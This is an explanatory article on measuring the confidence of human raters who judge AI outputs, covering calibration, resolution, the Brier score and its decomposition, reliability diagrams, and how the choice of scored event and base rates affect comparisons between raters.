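# Calibration versus resolution in scoring the confidence of human AI raters

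## What it means to score a rater's confidence

AI developers and researchers employ people, called raters, to judge what AI systems produce. A rater might decide whether an answer is correct, whether a reply is safe, or which of two drafts is better. The rater's judgment on one item is called a verdict. Many studies also ask raters how sure they are. A rater's confidence is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the rater assigns to a verdict being right.

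Suppose a rater marks each of 1,000 answers from an AI system as correct or incorrect and writes a confidence beside every mark. Experts then determine whether 200 of those answers are actually correct. An overseer (whoever relies on the marks, for example to train the system or decide whether to release it) can use those 200 as an answer key to work out how often the rater was right and whether the confidence was useful.

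The other 800 verdicts have no answer key. Some of them are wrong, and the overseer cannot see which. Low confidence ought to mark the verdicts to distrust, which the overseer can then drop or send to a more expensive judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people read a debate between two AI systems over which of two statements was true, then pick one and rate their confidence. Accuracy was 61.3% across all verdicts. It rose to 74.0% when the researchers kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, and to 75.0% with a threshold of 85, so confidence did help separate right verdicts from wrong ones. However, the threshold of 85 kept only 27.6% of the verdicts, and a quarter of those were still wrong.

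These judges reported 85 or more and were right 75% of the time, but that does not show they were overconfident. The scale ran from "not at all confident" at 0 to "extremely confident" at 100, and an 85 on such a scale does not correspond to any particular success rate. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) makes the general point that a rating of 4 means little outside its own experiment, whereas anyone can check a stated probability of 0.7 against how often the person was right.

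### Calibration and resolution

A confidence stated as a probability can be good in two separate ways. One is calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of verdicts at that confidence that are right. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, give the example of a person who assigns a probability of 0.8 to a set of statements. If 80% of the statements turn out true in the long run, the person is well calibrated. The person is overconfident if only 70% turn out true and underconfident if 95% do.

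Resolution is how much the share of correct verdicts varies from one confidence level to another. It is zero when verdicts at 90% confidence are correct only as often as verdicts at 60%. Resolution can be high even when the confidence numbers are inaccurate. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, makes this point about weather forecasts, whose resolution depends on whether they sort the cases into groups with different outcomes.

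Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. This is the base rate, the overall share of cases in which the scored event happens. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. A second forecaster says 10% on two-thirds of days and 70% on the rest, and it rains on 10% and 70% of those days respectively. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has resolution because the forecasts separate days when rain is likely from days when it is unlikely. If the second forecaster changed the 10% forecasts to 0% and the 70% forecasts to 100%, resolution would stay the same because the days would still be sorted into the same two groups. Calibration would get worse because it would still rain on 10% of the days given a 0% chance.

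Suppose a rater judges 200 AI answers, giving 100 verdicts at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%, and an overseer checks the verdicts. If 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are right, the rater is calibrated, and the overseer knows which group to recheck. If instead 75 are right in each group, overall accuracy and average confidence are still both 75%, so comparing the averages reveals no problem. But the rater is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, and the difference in confidence doesn't help the overseer decide what to recheck. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) calls a match between the averages "global balance" and notes that it is strictly weaker than calibration.

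Calibration and resolution are properties of a collection of verdicts. If a rater says 70% and is wrong, that doesn't show the confidence was mistaken, since three in ten such verdicts should be wrong. Lichtenstein and colleagues contrast this with a judge who assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements, of which only 25 prove true. That judge is clearly miscalibrated, but it took many statements to show it.

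### The Brier score

The usual way to put a number on all this is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. Four ratings are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Confidence | Verdict | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | right | 1 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
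| 80% | right | 1 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 70% | wrong | 0 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 60% | right | 1 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |

The differences add up to 0.70, and dividing by four gives a Brier score of 0.175. Most of the penalty comes from the one wrong verdict. A rater with the same verdicts who said 75% every time, the share that were right, would score 0.1875, which is slightly worse. Saying 100% every time would score 0.25, the same as saying 50% every time.

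The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop forecasters from "hedging", or forecasting whatever would score best instead of what they thought would happen. His version adds the squared differences between forecast and outcome for both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score. He scored ten real forecasts by hand and got 0.19, or about 0.095 on the modern scale. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart could have scored no better than 0.42 (0.21 on the modern scale), by saying 30% each time.

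Statisticians call a score of this kind proper. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, define a proper score as one whose expected penalty is smallest when the report equals the true probability, and a strictly proper score as one where no other report does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper. To see why, let p be the rater's real belief that a verdict is right and x the number the rater writes down. The rater expects a penalty of (1 − x)² with probability p and of x² with probability 1 − p. Together these come to:

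p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The rater's choice of x does not affect p(1 − p). The other term, (x − p)², is zero only when x equals p, so the honest report has the lowest expected score. A rater who believes 70% and writes 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Writing 50% raises it to 0.25, and writing 100% raises it to 0.30.

Many plausible scores lack this property. If the overseer used the absolute difference as the penalty instead of its square, the same rater, who is 70% sure, would expect a penalty of 0.42 for writing 70% and only 0.30 for writing 100%, and would learn to exaggerate. Brier thought forecasters scored under his own rule would soon learn that anyone who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself".

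A proper scoring rule encourages raters to report what they believe, but those beliefs may still be badly wrong. The rule also encourages honesty only if raters want a low average score. A monthly prize for the single best rater undermines that incentive, because a rater who would lose by reporting honestly can win by gambling on extreme numbers and getting lucky.

A more common mistake is to treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration alone. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compares 21 human judges of AI debates and uses the Brier score as its calibration measure. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate improved the calibration of human judges, from a Brier score of 0.272 to 0.231, and that consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Calibration may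 well have changed, and the study's plots do show overconfidence after consultancy. But a Brier score also falls when judges get more verdicts right, or when their confidence better separates right verdicts from wrong ones. For example, a rater who is right 95% of the time and always says 100% is slightly overconfident but scores 0.05, while a perfectly calibrated rater who is right half the time and always says 50% scores a worse 0.25. To tell such cases apart, researchers need the formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, which splits the score into calibration, resolution and a remainder that depends on the base rate.

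### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram, or calibration curve, shows much of this without any formula. It plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the observed share of right verdicts on the vertical axis. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe making one by collecting many confidence ratings on questions with known answers, grouping them into ranges such as 60 to 69%, computing the share correct in each range, and plotting it against the average stated confidence in that range.

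The diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right represents perfect calibration. Points below it show overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. Brier's paper contains data for an early example, 85 rain forecasts grouped into five classes by the stated chance of rain. Rain fell on 7% of the occasions in the lowest class (0 to 19%), on 10%, 29% and 40% in the next three, and on 50% in the highest (80 to 100%). The plotted points rise from each class to the next, so the forecaster could tell wetter occasions from drier ones. But above the lowest class they lie well below the diagonal, so those stated chances were too high. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

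A horizontal line at the base rate represents zero resolution. For the rater with 75 right verdicts in each pile, both points sit on this line at 75%, one above the diagonal and one below it. For the rater with 90 and 60 right, both points sit on the diagonal instead. A flatter curve means less resolution, and the gap between the curve and the diagonal shows the calibration error. This gap differs from the Brier score, although *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a user guide from the European weather centre ECMWF, equates the two. The rater who always says 50% and is right half the time has a point exactly on the diagonal but a Brier score of 0.25.

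Most diagrams add a histogram along the bottom with the number of reports at each level, and it deserves as much attention as the curve. Among other things, it shows which points rest on almost no data. In an ECMWF example, heavy rain followed 80% of the forecasts that gave it a 90% chance, which looks respectable, but the guide advises very little trust in the point because there were so few of these forecasts. An overseer may have only 200 checked verdicts, far fewer than the forecasts a weather service can pool. The illustration in the Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, for example, covers every grid point in North America over 16 years.

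The histogram also shows whether a rater ever expresses much confidence. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a comparison of debate and consultancy with human and AI experts, found the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy (the expected calibration error) in AI debates when it counted the judges' probabilities at every turn. This is likely because many of those probabilities lay between 50 and 60%, where judges were better calibrated than elsewhere. In the 90 to 100% range, judges were overconfident in every setting.

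In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found the opposite habit. They asked people for the probability that an AI system's answer was correct, and for multiple-choice questions the estimates clustered at the high end, far above the systems' real accuracy. People were also only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The systems were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which have long since been overtaken, so the size of the error reflects the systems of that time.

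### Other names for the same two properties

Meteorologists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers developed these ideas partly independently, and they use different terms for them. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert describe reliability and resolution as two independent attributes of a forecast. In *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a recent psychology review, Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues (2026) separate calibration from sensitivity, which is much the same distinction.

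| Field | Names for calibration or its failure | Names for resolution or close relatives | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteorology | reliability; over- and under-forecasting | resolution, discrimination | JWGFVR; Zhu and Ebert |
| Psychology of metacognition (people's judgments of their own thinking) | absolute accuracy; metacognitive bias; over- or underconfidence | metacognitive sensitivity, relative accuracy, discrimination, reliability | Fleming and Lau; Pournaghdali and colleagues |
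| Older research on judgment | realism, appropriateness of confidence, external validity, secondary validity | resolution | Lichtenstein and colleagues |
| Statistics and machine learning | reliability, miscalibration | discrimination, refinement, sharpness | Dimitriadis and colleagues; Charpentier and Fernandes Machado |

The names within a cell are not always exact synonyms. Metacognitive bias usually refers to the overall level of confidence, so a rater who is overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60% can have no bias on average and still be miscalibrated. Discrimination measures whether right verdicts received higher confidence than wrong ones, whereas resolution measures how the share of right verdicts differs across confidence levels. Sharpness, as JWGFVR uses the word, depends only on the reported confidence, so a rater who reports 100% for everything is as sharp as possible but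 has no resolution.

The word "reliability" causes the most confusion. Meteorologists use it to mean calibration, but Fleming and Lau list it as a synonym for metacognitive sensitivity, which is resolution.

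## Choosing what the confidence is about

An overseer can ask a rater for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the AI's output is correct. Alternatively, the overseer can ask first for a verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and then for the probability that this verdict is right. Steyvers and colleagues asked people for the probability that an AI system's answer was correct, while Carro and colleagues had people pick a statement and then rate their confidence in their choice.

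For questions with two possible answers, Lichtenstein and colleagues call these the full-range and half-range methods. The half-range method runs from 50% to 100%, because someone who has picked the likelier answer should give it at least 50%. Fleming and Lau describe a similar division in psychology between type 1 judgments, which are about the world, and type 2 judgments, which are about whether a person's type 1 judgments were right.

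When there are only two possible verdicts, an overseer can convert between the probability that an output is correct and the rater's confidence in their verdict. A rater who gives an output a 20% chance of being correct has in effect marked it "incorrect" with 80% confidence. The conversion doesn't change the Brier score. If the output is in fact incorrect, the penalty is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 before the conversion and (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 after it. But calibration and resolution can change, because both depend on which ratings share a confidence level, and the conversion moves ratings between levels.

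### One rater scored two ways

Suppose a rater gives half of an AI system's outputs an 80% chance of being correct and the other half a 20% chance, and that 80% of the first group and 20% of the second turn out to be correct, or 50% overall. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share correct in each group and the overall share. If the confidence is about whether the output is correct, each group is 30 points from the overall 50%, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. If it is about whether the rater's verdict is right, the 20% ratings become verdicts of "incorrect" at 80% confidence. All the items then fall into one group, in which 80% of verdicts are right. That is also the overall share, so resolution is zero.

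| | Event: the output is correct | Event: the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence levels in use | 20% and 80% | 80% |
| Base rate | 50% | 80% |
| Uncertainty term | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.09 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Both columns accurately describe the same rater, who is good at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones but has no idea which of their own verdicts are mistaken. One verdict in five is wrong, and all of them carry the same confidence, so the overseer can do no better than choose which to recheck at random.

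Compare the earlier rater who got 90 of 100 verdicts right at 90% confidence and 60 of 100 at 60%. Assume that half the verdicts at each level were "correct" and half "incorrect", and that both kinds were right equally often. Scored on the output, this rater's resolution is 0.085, slightly worse than the 80/20 rater's 0.09. Scored on the verdict it is 0.0225, which is better than zero. The two raters change places because, in balanced cases like these:

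resolution on outputs = resolution on verdicts + (accuracy − 0.5)²

The 80/20 rater's resolution of 0.09 comes entirely from accuracy. The other rater is right 75% of the time, so 0.0625 of that rater's resolution comes from accuracy and the remaining 0.0225 from confidence. An overseer who selects raters for their resolution on outputs is therefore selecting mostly for accuracy.

Resolution on outputs can be perfect even when every verdict is wrong. In the experiment behind *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people gave the probability that a cell in an image was a blast, a type of immature blood cell. Half of the cells were blasts, so the highest possible resolution was 0.25. A person who was completely certain and wrong about every cell would reach it, because their answers would still separate the blasts perfectly from the other cells. Their calibration error would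 be 1, the worst possible value. Scored on verdicts, the same person would have a resolution of zero, because all their verdicts would be equally confident and equally wrong.

### How the choice affects calibration

In *On the evaluation of probability judgments* (1993), Varda Liberman and Amos Tversky distinguish two ways of recording the same judgments. The designated form fixes in advance which outcome counts as the event, for example rain rather than no rain. The inclusive form enters every event together with its complement, so a 70% chance of rain also counts as a 30% chance of no rain. They showed that the calibration and resolution figures from the two forms measure different characteristics of judgment, and that the designated figures depend on how the outcomes are coded. Tversky had summarised the argument in *Decision Under Conflict* (1992), a report to the US Air Force office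 that funded the research.

A rater who leans towards rejecting outputs can look perfectly calibrated when scored on the verdict but not when scored on the output. Suppose the rater says 80% on half of the items and 20% on the other half, but 90% of the first group and 30% of the second are correct. Scored on the output, both numbers are ten points too low, and the calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. Scored on the verdict, the rater's stated confidence is always 80%. The "correct" verdicts are right 90% of the time and the "incorrect" ones 70%, which averages to the same 80%. The inclusive form hides the lean in the same way, because it also pools the 90% with the 70%. An overseer who scores verdicts can still find the lean by drawing separate calibration curves for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts.

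If the overseer scores "the output is incorrect" instead of "the output is correct" on every item, all the squared terms stay the same, because the change replaces each stated probability and each observed share with one minus its value. Only the sign of the average error reverses. The squared terms can change when the overseer recodes only some items. Scoring whether the rater's verdict is right does this, because it recodes only the items that the rater put below 50%.

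### Choosing between two outputs

Many raters compare two drafts instead of marking one. For these comparisons, the natural event to score is that the chosen draft is the better one, with confidence from 50 to 100%. The uncertainty term then reflects the rater's ability to pick the better draft, which Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest calling "knowledge". An overseer could instead score the event "the first draft is better", but the order of the drafts is usually arbitrary, and Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that the term would then reflect only how someone happened to arrange the right answers. The lower limit on confidence depends on the number of options, so it is 25% for picking the best of four drafts, and there is no such limit for an open question such as where a proof goes wrong.

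The alternative is to name one draft and ask how likely it is to be better, but people's answers for two competing options don't always add up to 100%. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked 75 basketball fans for the probability that a named team would win a game. When the question mentioned only that game, the average was 73% for the Raptors to beat the Hornets and 35% for the Hornets to beat the Raptors, or 108% in total. When the question listed other dates when the teams would meet, the averages were 63% and 36%. These gaps are small, but an overseer who turns "35% for the second draft" into "65% for the first" assumes an answer the rater might not have given.

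The way of asking for a probability can also affect calibration directly. Ronis and Yates (1987), in *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, compared three methods of asking for probabilities about basketball games and general knowledge. One method gave people an irrelevant cue, which raised their confidence and worsened their calibration. If raters choose a draft before giving a number, the overseer doesn't have to name one in the question. If the form must name one, it should name each draft equally often.

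McAnally, Morris and Best (2017), in *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection*, used the verdict-first design on a task somewhat like looking for errors. Ten people saw eight symbols on a radar-like display, then a second display after a quarter-second mask. They said whether any symbol had changed shape and rated their confidence in that answer from 0.5 to 1. They caught about 76% of the changes and were right on about 82% of the trials without one, whether changes occurred on 25% or 75% of trials. But resolution, as a fraction of the uncertainty term, was 0.19 when changes were common and 0.10 when they were rare. McAnally and colleagues suggest that seeing a change gives people a stronger signal than failing to see one. The result is tentative, because a second measure of how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, based on a model of noisy evidence,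 showed no such difference. If the result carries over to raters who look for faults in AI outputs, a test set with many faulty outputs will make their confidence look more informative than it is in ordinary work.

Verdict-first forms also need to let raters retract a verdict. A rater who picks the first draft and then reports 40% confidence in that choice has either had second thoughts or misread the scale. The overseer should ask which, because silently switching the verdict to the second draft would be a guess. Raters may also enter 50% when they think two drafts are equally good, which is different from having no idea which is better. A separate button for ties distinguishes the two.

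### "Cannot assess"

Some raters will decline to judge an item, perhaps because it is in a language they don't read. Recording this as 50% would misrepresent the rater, who has not claimed that the chances are even. Many such entries will look like severe underconfidence if 80% of the outputs are correct, and like perfect calibration if half are. When the confidence is about whether the rater's verdict is right, a declined item can't be scored because there is no verdict.

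Leaving these items out makes raters hard to compare. Suppose one rater judges 160 of 200 items and gets 136 right (85%), while another judges all 200 and gets 150 right (75%). On the 160 items they share, the second rater may have got 132 right (82.5%). The gap on those items would then be 2.5 points instead of 10, with the other 7.5 due to the 40 items the first rater skipped. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) handles the same problem in AI systems. It compares three sources of a model's confidence, which were available for 1,166, 2,400 and 2,451 test questions, and makes the like-for-like comparison only on the 842 questions that had all three. Raters can be compared in the same way, but the shared items exclude any that a rater found too hard to judge, so an overseer should report the share of skipped items beside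 every score.

Letting raters abstain without penalty also undermines their incentive to be honest. A rater who is 55% sure of a verdict expects a Brier penalty of about 0.25 for reporting that confidence and none for clicking "cannot assess". A fixed penalty for abstaining can correct this. If that penalty is 0.16, a rater who wants the lowest expected penalty will abstain only when less than 80% sure, because the expected penalty for an honest report, p(1 − p), is above 0.16 only then. The overseer can set the abstention penalty to match the confidence below which an item would be rechecked anyway. In a study with no money at stake, it is simpler to ask raters who abstain for their best guess as well.

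### Words and rating scales

Many forms ask for confidence in words or on a scale from 1 to 7. Each point on the scale needs a probability before calibration can be measured. *The Probabilities of Unique Events* used a seven-point scale from "Impossible" through "As likely as not" to "Certain". Equal spacing would put "Probable", the fifth point, at 67%, but the word doesn't have to mean that. An overseer also can't assume that raters share a meaning, since Dhami and Wallsten, in *Interpersonal comparison of subjective probabilities*, found extreme differences in how people understood such phrases.

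The way an overseer converts ratings into probabilities can create or remove a calibration error. Suppose a rater gives 100 verdicts a 7, of which 90 are right, and 100 verdicts a 4, of which 60 are right. If the overseer reads 7 as 100% and 4 as 50%, the calibration error is 0.01. If the overseer reads them as 90% and 60%, the error is zero. But those percentages were taken from the same verdicts, so they were bound to fit, and only new verdicts can test them.

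Overseers can misread even numerical scales. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* (Guggenmos and Wyart, 2022) uses a confidence scale on which 0 means a pure guess between two options and 1 means certainty. A rating of 0.6 on this scale means 80% confidence, so an overseer who read it as 60% would find underconfidence that isn't there.

Ranking measures avoid the problem because they use only the order of the ratings. One is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For the rater with the 7s and 4s, it is 0.70 under any mapping that keeps 7 above 4. Liberman and Tversky also developed an ordinal measure of resolution, as Tversky reports. A rater can do well on such a measure while using hardly any of the scale. Guggenmos and Wyart give the example of someone who always chooses the second-lowest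 rating when right and the lowest when wrong. If one rater's 5 means the same as another's 3, pooling their ratings distorts the order, so the overseer should compute ranking measures for each rater separately.

Preference forms often combine the verdict and the confidence in one scale. Fleming and Lau describe a scale from 1 (sure of A) to 6 (sure of B), with 3 and 4 as weak choices of A and B. To score confidence in the verdict, the overseer has to fold the scale so that 1 and 6 both count as high confidence. On a seven-point version, the middle point is not a verdict and belongs with the ties or abstentions. Folding works only if the labels are about sureness. Labels that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better" measure the size of the difference, which is separate from confidence because a rater can be certain that A is slightly better.

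### Which event to score

| Purpose | Event to score |
|---|---|
| Estimating what share of outputs are correct, or using the ratings as probabilities in training | The output is correct |
| Deciding which verdicts to recheck, drop or give less weight | The verdict is right |
| Comparing two drafts | The chosen draft is the better one |
| Finding a lean towards accepting or rejecting outputs | The output is correct, or the verdict is right with "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts scored separately |
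| Analysing old ratings in words or on a 1-to-7 scale | The verdict is right, with ranking measures for each rater |

An overseer designing a new form does best to ask raters for a verdict first and then for the probability, from 50 to 100%, that it is right. For two-way judgments, the overseer can convert these answers and compute both kinds of score, whereas an answer of 50% to the full-range question leaves no verdict to score. From here on, the scored event is that the rater's own verdict is right, except where the report names the output as the event.

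## Splitting the Brier score into calibration, resolution and uncertainty

The example from here on uses two invented raters. Each gives 200 verdicts and gets 140 right. Rater A states 70% confidence every time, while Rater B states 100% on half of the verdicts and 80% on the rest.

| Rater | Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| B | 100% | 100 | 90 | 90% |
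| B | 80% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Rater A is perfectly calibrated, but A's confidence doesn't help an overseer find the 60 wrong verdicts. Rater B is overconfident at both levels, and badly so at 80%, where half the verdicts are wrong. Yet 50 of B's 60 mistakes are in the 80% group, so an overseer can find most of them by checking that group first.

Rater A's Brier score is 0.21: the 140 right verdicts cost 0.09 each and the 60 wrong ones 0.49 each, which makes 42 in total, or 0.21 per verdict. Rater B's 200 squared errors add up as follows:

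| Confidence | Outcome | Verdicts | Squared error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | right | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | wrong | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 80% | right | 50 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 80% | wrong | 50 | 0.64 | 32 |

The total is 44, so B's Brier score is 0.22. A therefore ranks above B, although only B's confidence gives any information about which verdicts are wrong. Splitting the score into its parts shows why A ranks higher.

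### The derivation

Sort a rater's verdicts into groups, so that every verdict in a group has the same stated confidence. Five symbols are enough:

- cₖ is the confidence stated in group k
- aₖ is the share of verdicts in group k that are right
- wₖ is the share of all verdicts that fall in group k
- b is the base rate, here the share of all verdicts that are right
- Σ means "add up over all the groups"

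Start with a single group. A share aₖ of its verdicts are right and cost (1 − cₖ)² each. The rest are wrong and cost cₖ² each. The average penalty in the group is therefore:

aₖ(1 − cₖ)² + (1 − aₖ)cₖ² = cₖ² − 2aₖcₖ + aₖ

Adding and subtracting aₖ² turns part of this into a perfect square:

(cₖ² − 2aₖcₖ + aₖ²) + (aₖ − aₖ²) = (cₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ)

The algebra is the same as in the proof that the Brier score is proper, with the observed share of right verdicts in place of the rater's belief. The result is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 for Rater B's verdicts at 100% and 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 for those at 80%.

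Next, average over the groups, giving each its weight wₖ:

Brier = Σ wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)² + Σ wₖaₖ(1 − aₖ)

The calibration error is the sum of squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, which is 0.05 for Rater B. The other sum, 0.17 for Rater B, is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups, counting a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It is zero only if, in each group, all the verdicts are right or all are wrong.

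The last step splits this variance. Because the group shares average out to the base rate, Σ wₖaₖ = b, the variance equals b − Σ wₖaₖ². Resolution is the average squared gap between the group shares and the base rate, and multiplying it out gives:

Σ wₖ(aₖ − b)² = Σ wₖaₖ² − b²

So Σ wₖaₖ² equals b² plus resolution, and the variance inside the groups is b − b² minus resolution. Putting everything together:

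Brier = Σ wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ wₖ(aₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

or, in words:

**Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty**

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.05 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.22 |

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) points out that the last step is the law of total variance. The variance of all the outcomes equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance between them. For Rater B, that is 0.21 = 0.17 + 0.04. The 0.04 is the resolution, the part of the variation between right and wrong verdicts that the confidence levels account for.

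### Sanders and Murphy

In *External Correspondence*, a review of these methods, the psychologist J. Frank Yates (1982) reports that the meteorologist Frederick Sanders was apparently the first to split the score, in 1963. Sanders had two terms, the calibration error and the average variance within the groups. Confusingly, he called the variance "resolution", although a forecaster wants it as small as possible.

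Allan Murphy described several decompositions in the early 1970s, and the three-term version of 1973 became the standard. In Yates's account, Murphy divided Sanders's variance into a part that outside forces determine, b(1 − b), and a part that the forecaster controls. A weather forecaster can't change how often it rains, so it makes sense to separate out the first part. Murphy's resolution is highest when Sanders's resolution is lowest, and both reflect how well the forecaster tells occasions when the event will happen from those when it won't.

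*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that resolution does not show whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence. Suppose Rater B swapped the two confidence labels, stating 80% on the verdicts that are right 90% of the time and 100% on those that are right half the time. Resolution would still be 0.04, but the calibration error would rise from 0.05 to 0.13 and the Brier score to 0.30. An overseer therefore needs to see the calibration curve as well as the resolution to check that accuracy rises with confidence.

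### Why a lower score does not mean better calibration

The uncertainty term is 0.21 for both raters. Rater B's miscalibration adds 0.05 and B's resolution subtracts only 0.04, so B's score of 0.22 is slightly worse than the other rater's. The Brier score weights calibration and resolution equally, which may not be right for a given overseer.

The ranking would reverse if Rater B had stated 70% instead of 80% on the weaker group. B's calibration error would then be 0.025 and its Brier score 0.195, which is better than A's 0.21 even though B would still be miscalibrated and A perfectly calibrated. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, measured the calibration of AI models separately for this reason.

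The Brier score can also be the same for different kinds of miscalibration. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated groups of 1,000 patients with known risks. One set of predictions was ten percentage points too high for nearly everyone, and another was off by ten points in a random direction. The average prediction was 9.5 points too high in the first set and about right in the second. The median Brier score was still 0.176 in both, because the formula squares each error and so removes its sign.

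People's real judgments can closely resemble Rater B's. In the blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, one group of 100 novices started with a calibration error of about 0.063 and a resolution of about 0.058. With an uncertainty term of 0.25, their Brier score was roughly 0.255, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% for every cell. They put about 70% of the cells on the correct side of 50%, so they had some ability to tell blasts from other cells, but their extreme probabilities cancelled out the benefit.

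The same group practised with an AI system that gave cautious probabilities, then judged new cells alone. Their calibration error fell to about 0.041 and their resolution rose by 0.010, which implies a Brier score of about 0.22. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement came from calibration. The rise in resolution was not credibly larger than in the groups that had seen the AI's predictions in other forms, so people probably learned from the cautious probabilities to be less extreme, rather than to recognise the hard cells.

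*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* reports the opposite case, similar calibration with unequal resolution. The researchers had predicted that three sources of an AI model's confidence would differ in calibration, but the expected calibration errors ranged only from 0.036 to 0.043, a gap small enough to be chance. Confidence based on consensus in the model's behaviour had more than double the resolution of the confidence it stated in words. Measuring calibration alone would have missed this difference, though the comparison is rough because the sources covered partly different questions.

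### Different base rates

Raw Brier scores are especially misleading when people judge different sets of cases. Yates gives the example of two diagnosticians who each estimate the probability of a certain disease for every patient in a large pool. The first, who scores 0.13, seems far better than the second, who scores 0.23, but only 10% of the first diagnostician's patients have the disease, compared with 45% of the second's.

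| | Diagnostician with few sick patients | Diagnostician with many sick patients |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 45% |
| Brier score | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.2475 |
| Calibration error − resolution | +0.04 | −0.0175 |

With a base rate of 10%, anyone could score 0.09 by saying 10% for every patient. The diagnostician who scored 0.13 did worse, so their calibration error must be at least 0.04. The diagnostician who scored 0.23 did better than the 0.2475 they would have scored by saying 45% every time. Yates concludes that comparisons of skill should leave out the uncertainty term.

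When raters give the probability that an AI output is correct, their Brier scores also depend on the share of correct outputs on their lists. If 95% of the outputs on a rater's list are correct, the rater can score 0.0475 by writing 95% throughout. A rater whose list is half correct would score 0.25 by writing 50% throughout. An overseer who paid bonuses on raw scores would reward raters for getting easier lists.

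Subtracting the uncertainty term helps, but it does not make all lists comparable. Hoessly simulated two populations in which half of the people had the outcome. In one, the true risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and predictions that were wrong by up to 20 points had a median Brier score of 0.179. In the other, the true risks lay closer to 50%, and even predictions that matched them exactly scored 0.200. Nobody can achieve high resolution if the true risks are all close to 50%. You can't tell this from the base rate, which is only the average risk.

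A rater's resolution can therefore be low either because the items offered little to go on or because the rater failed to use what was there. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado separate these two causes in theory. In their example, an event has a 90% chance in half of the cases and a 10% chance in the rest, and anyone can see which cases are which. A forecaster who says 50% every time is calibrated and scores 0.25, while one who uses the visible difference scores 0.09. The gap of 0.16 measures the available information that the first forecaster didn't use. With real AI outputs, nobody knows the true probabilities, so an overseer can only estimate this gap, for example by comparing raters with a better-informed judge.

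Comparing raters is safer when they judge the same items. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares AI forecasters this way, averaging the difference between two models' squared errors over the questions both answered. Pairing the answers removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others.

### When the event is the rater's own verdict

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review, describes the uncertainty term as a measure of how difficult the forecasting problem is in general. That description fits events such as rain or an AI output being correct, but it doesn't quite fit the event scored here, which is whether the rater's own verdict is right. The base rate of that event is the rater's accuracy, so the uncertainty term is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), as Yang and colleagues note for AI models that rate their own answers.

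| Accuracy | Uncertainty term |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.0475 |

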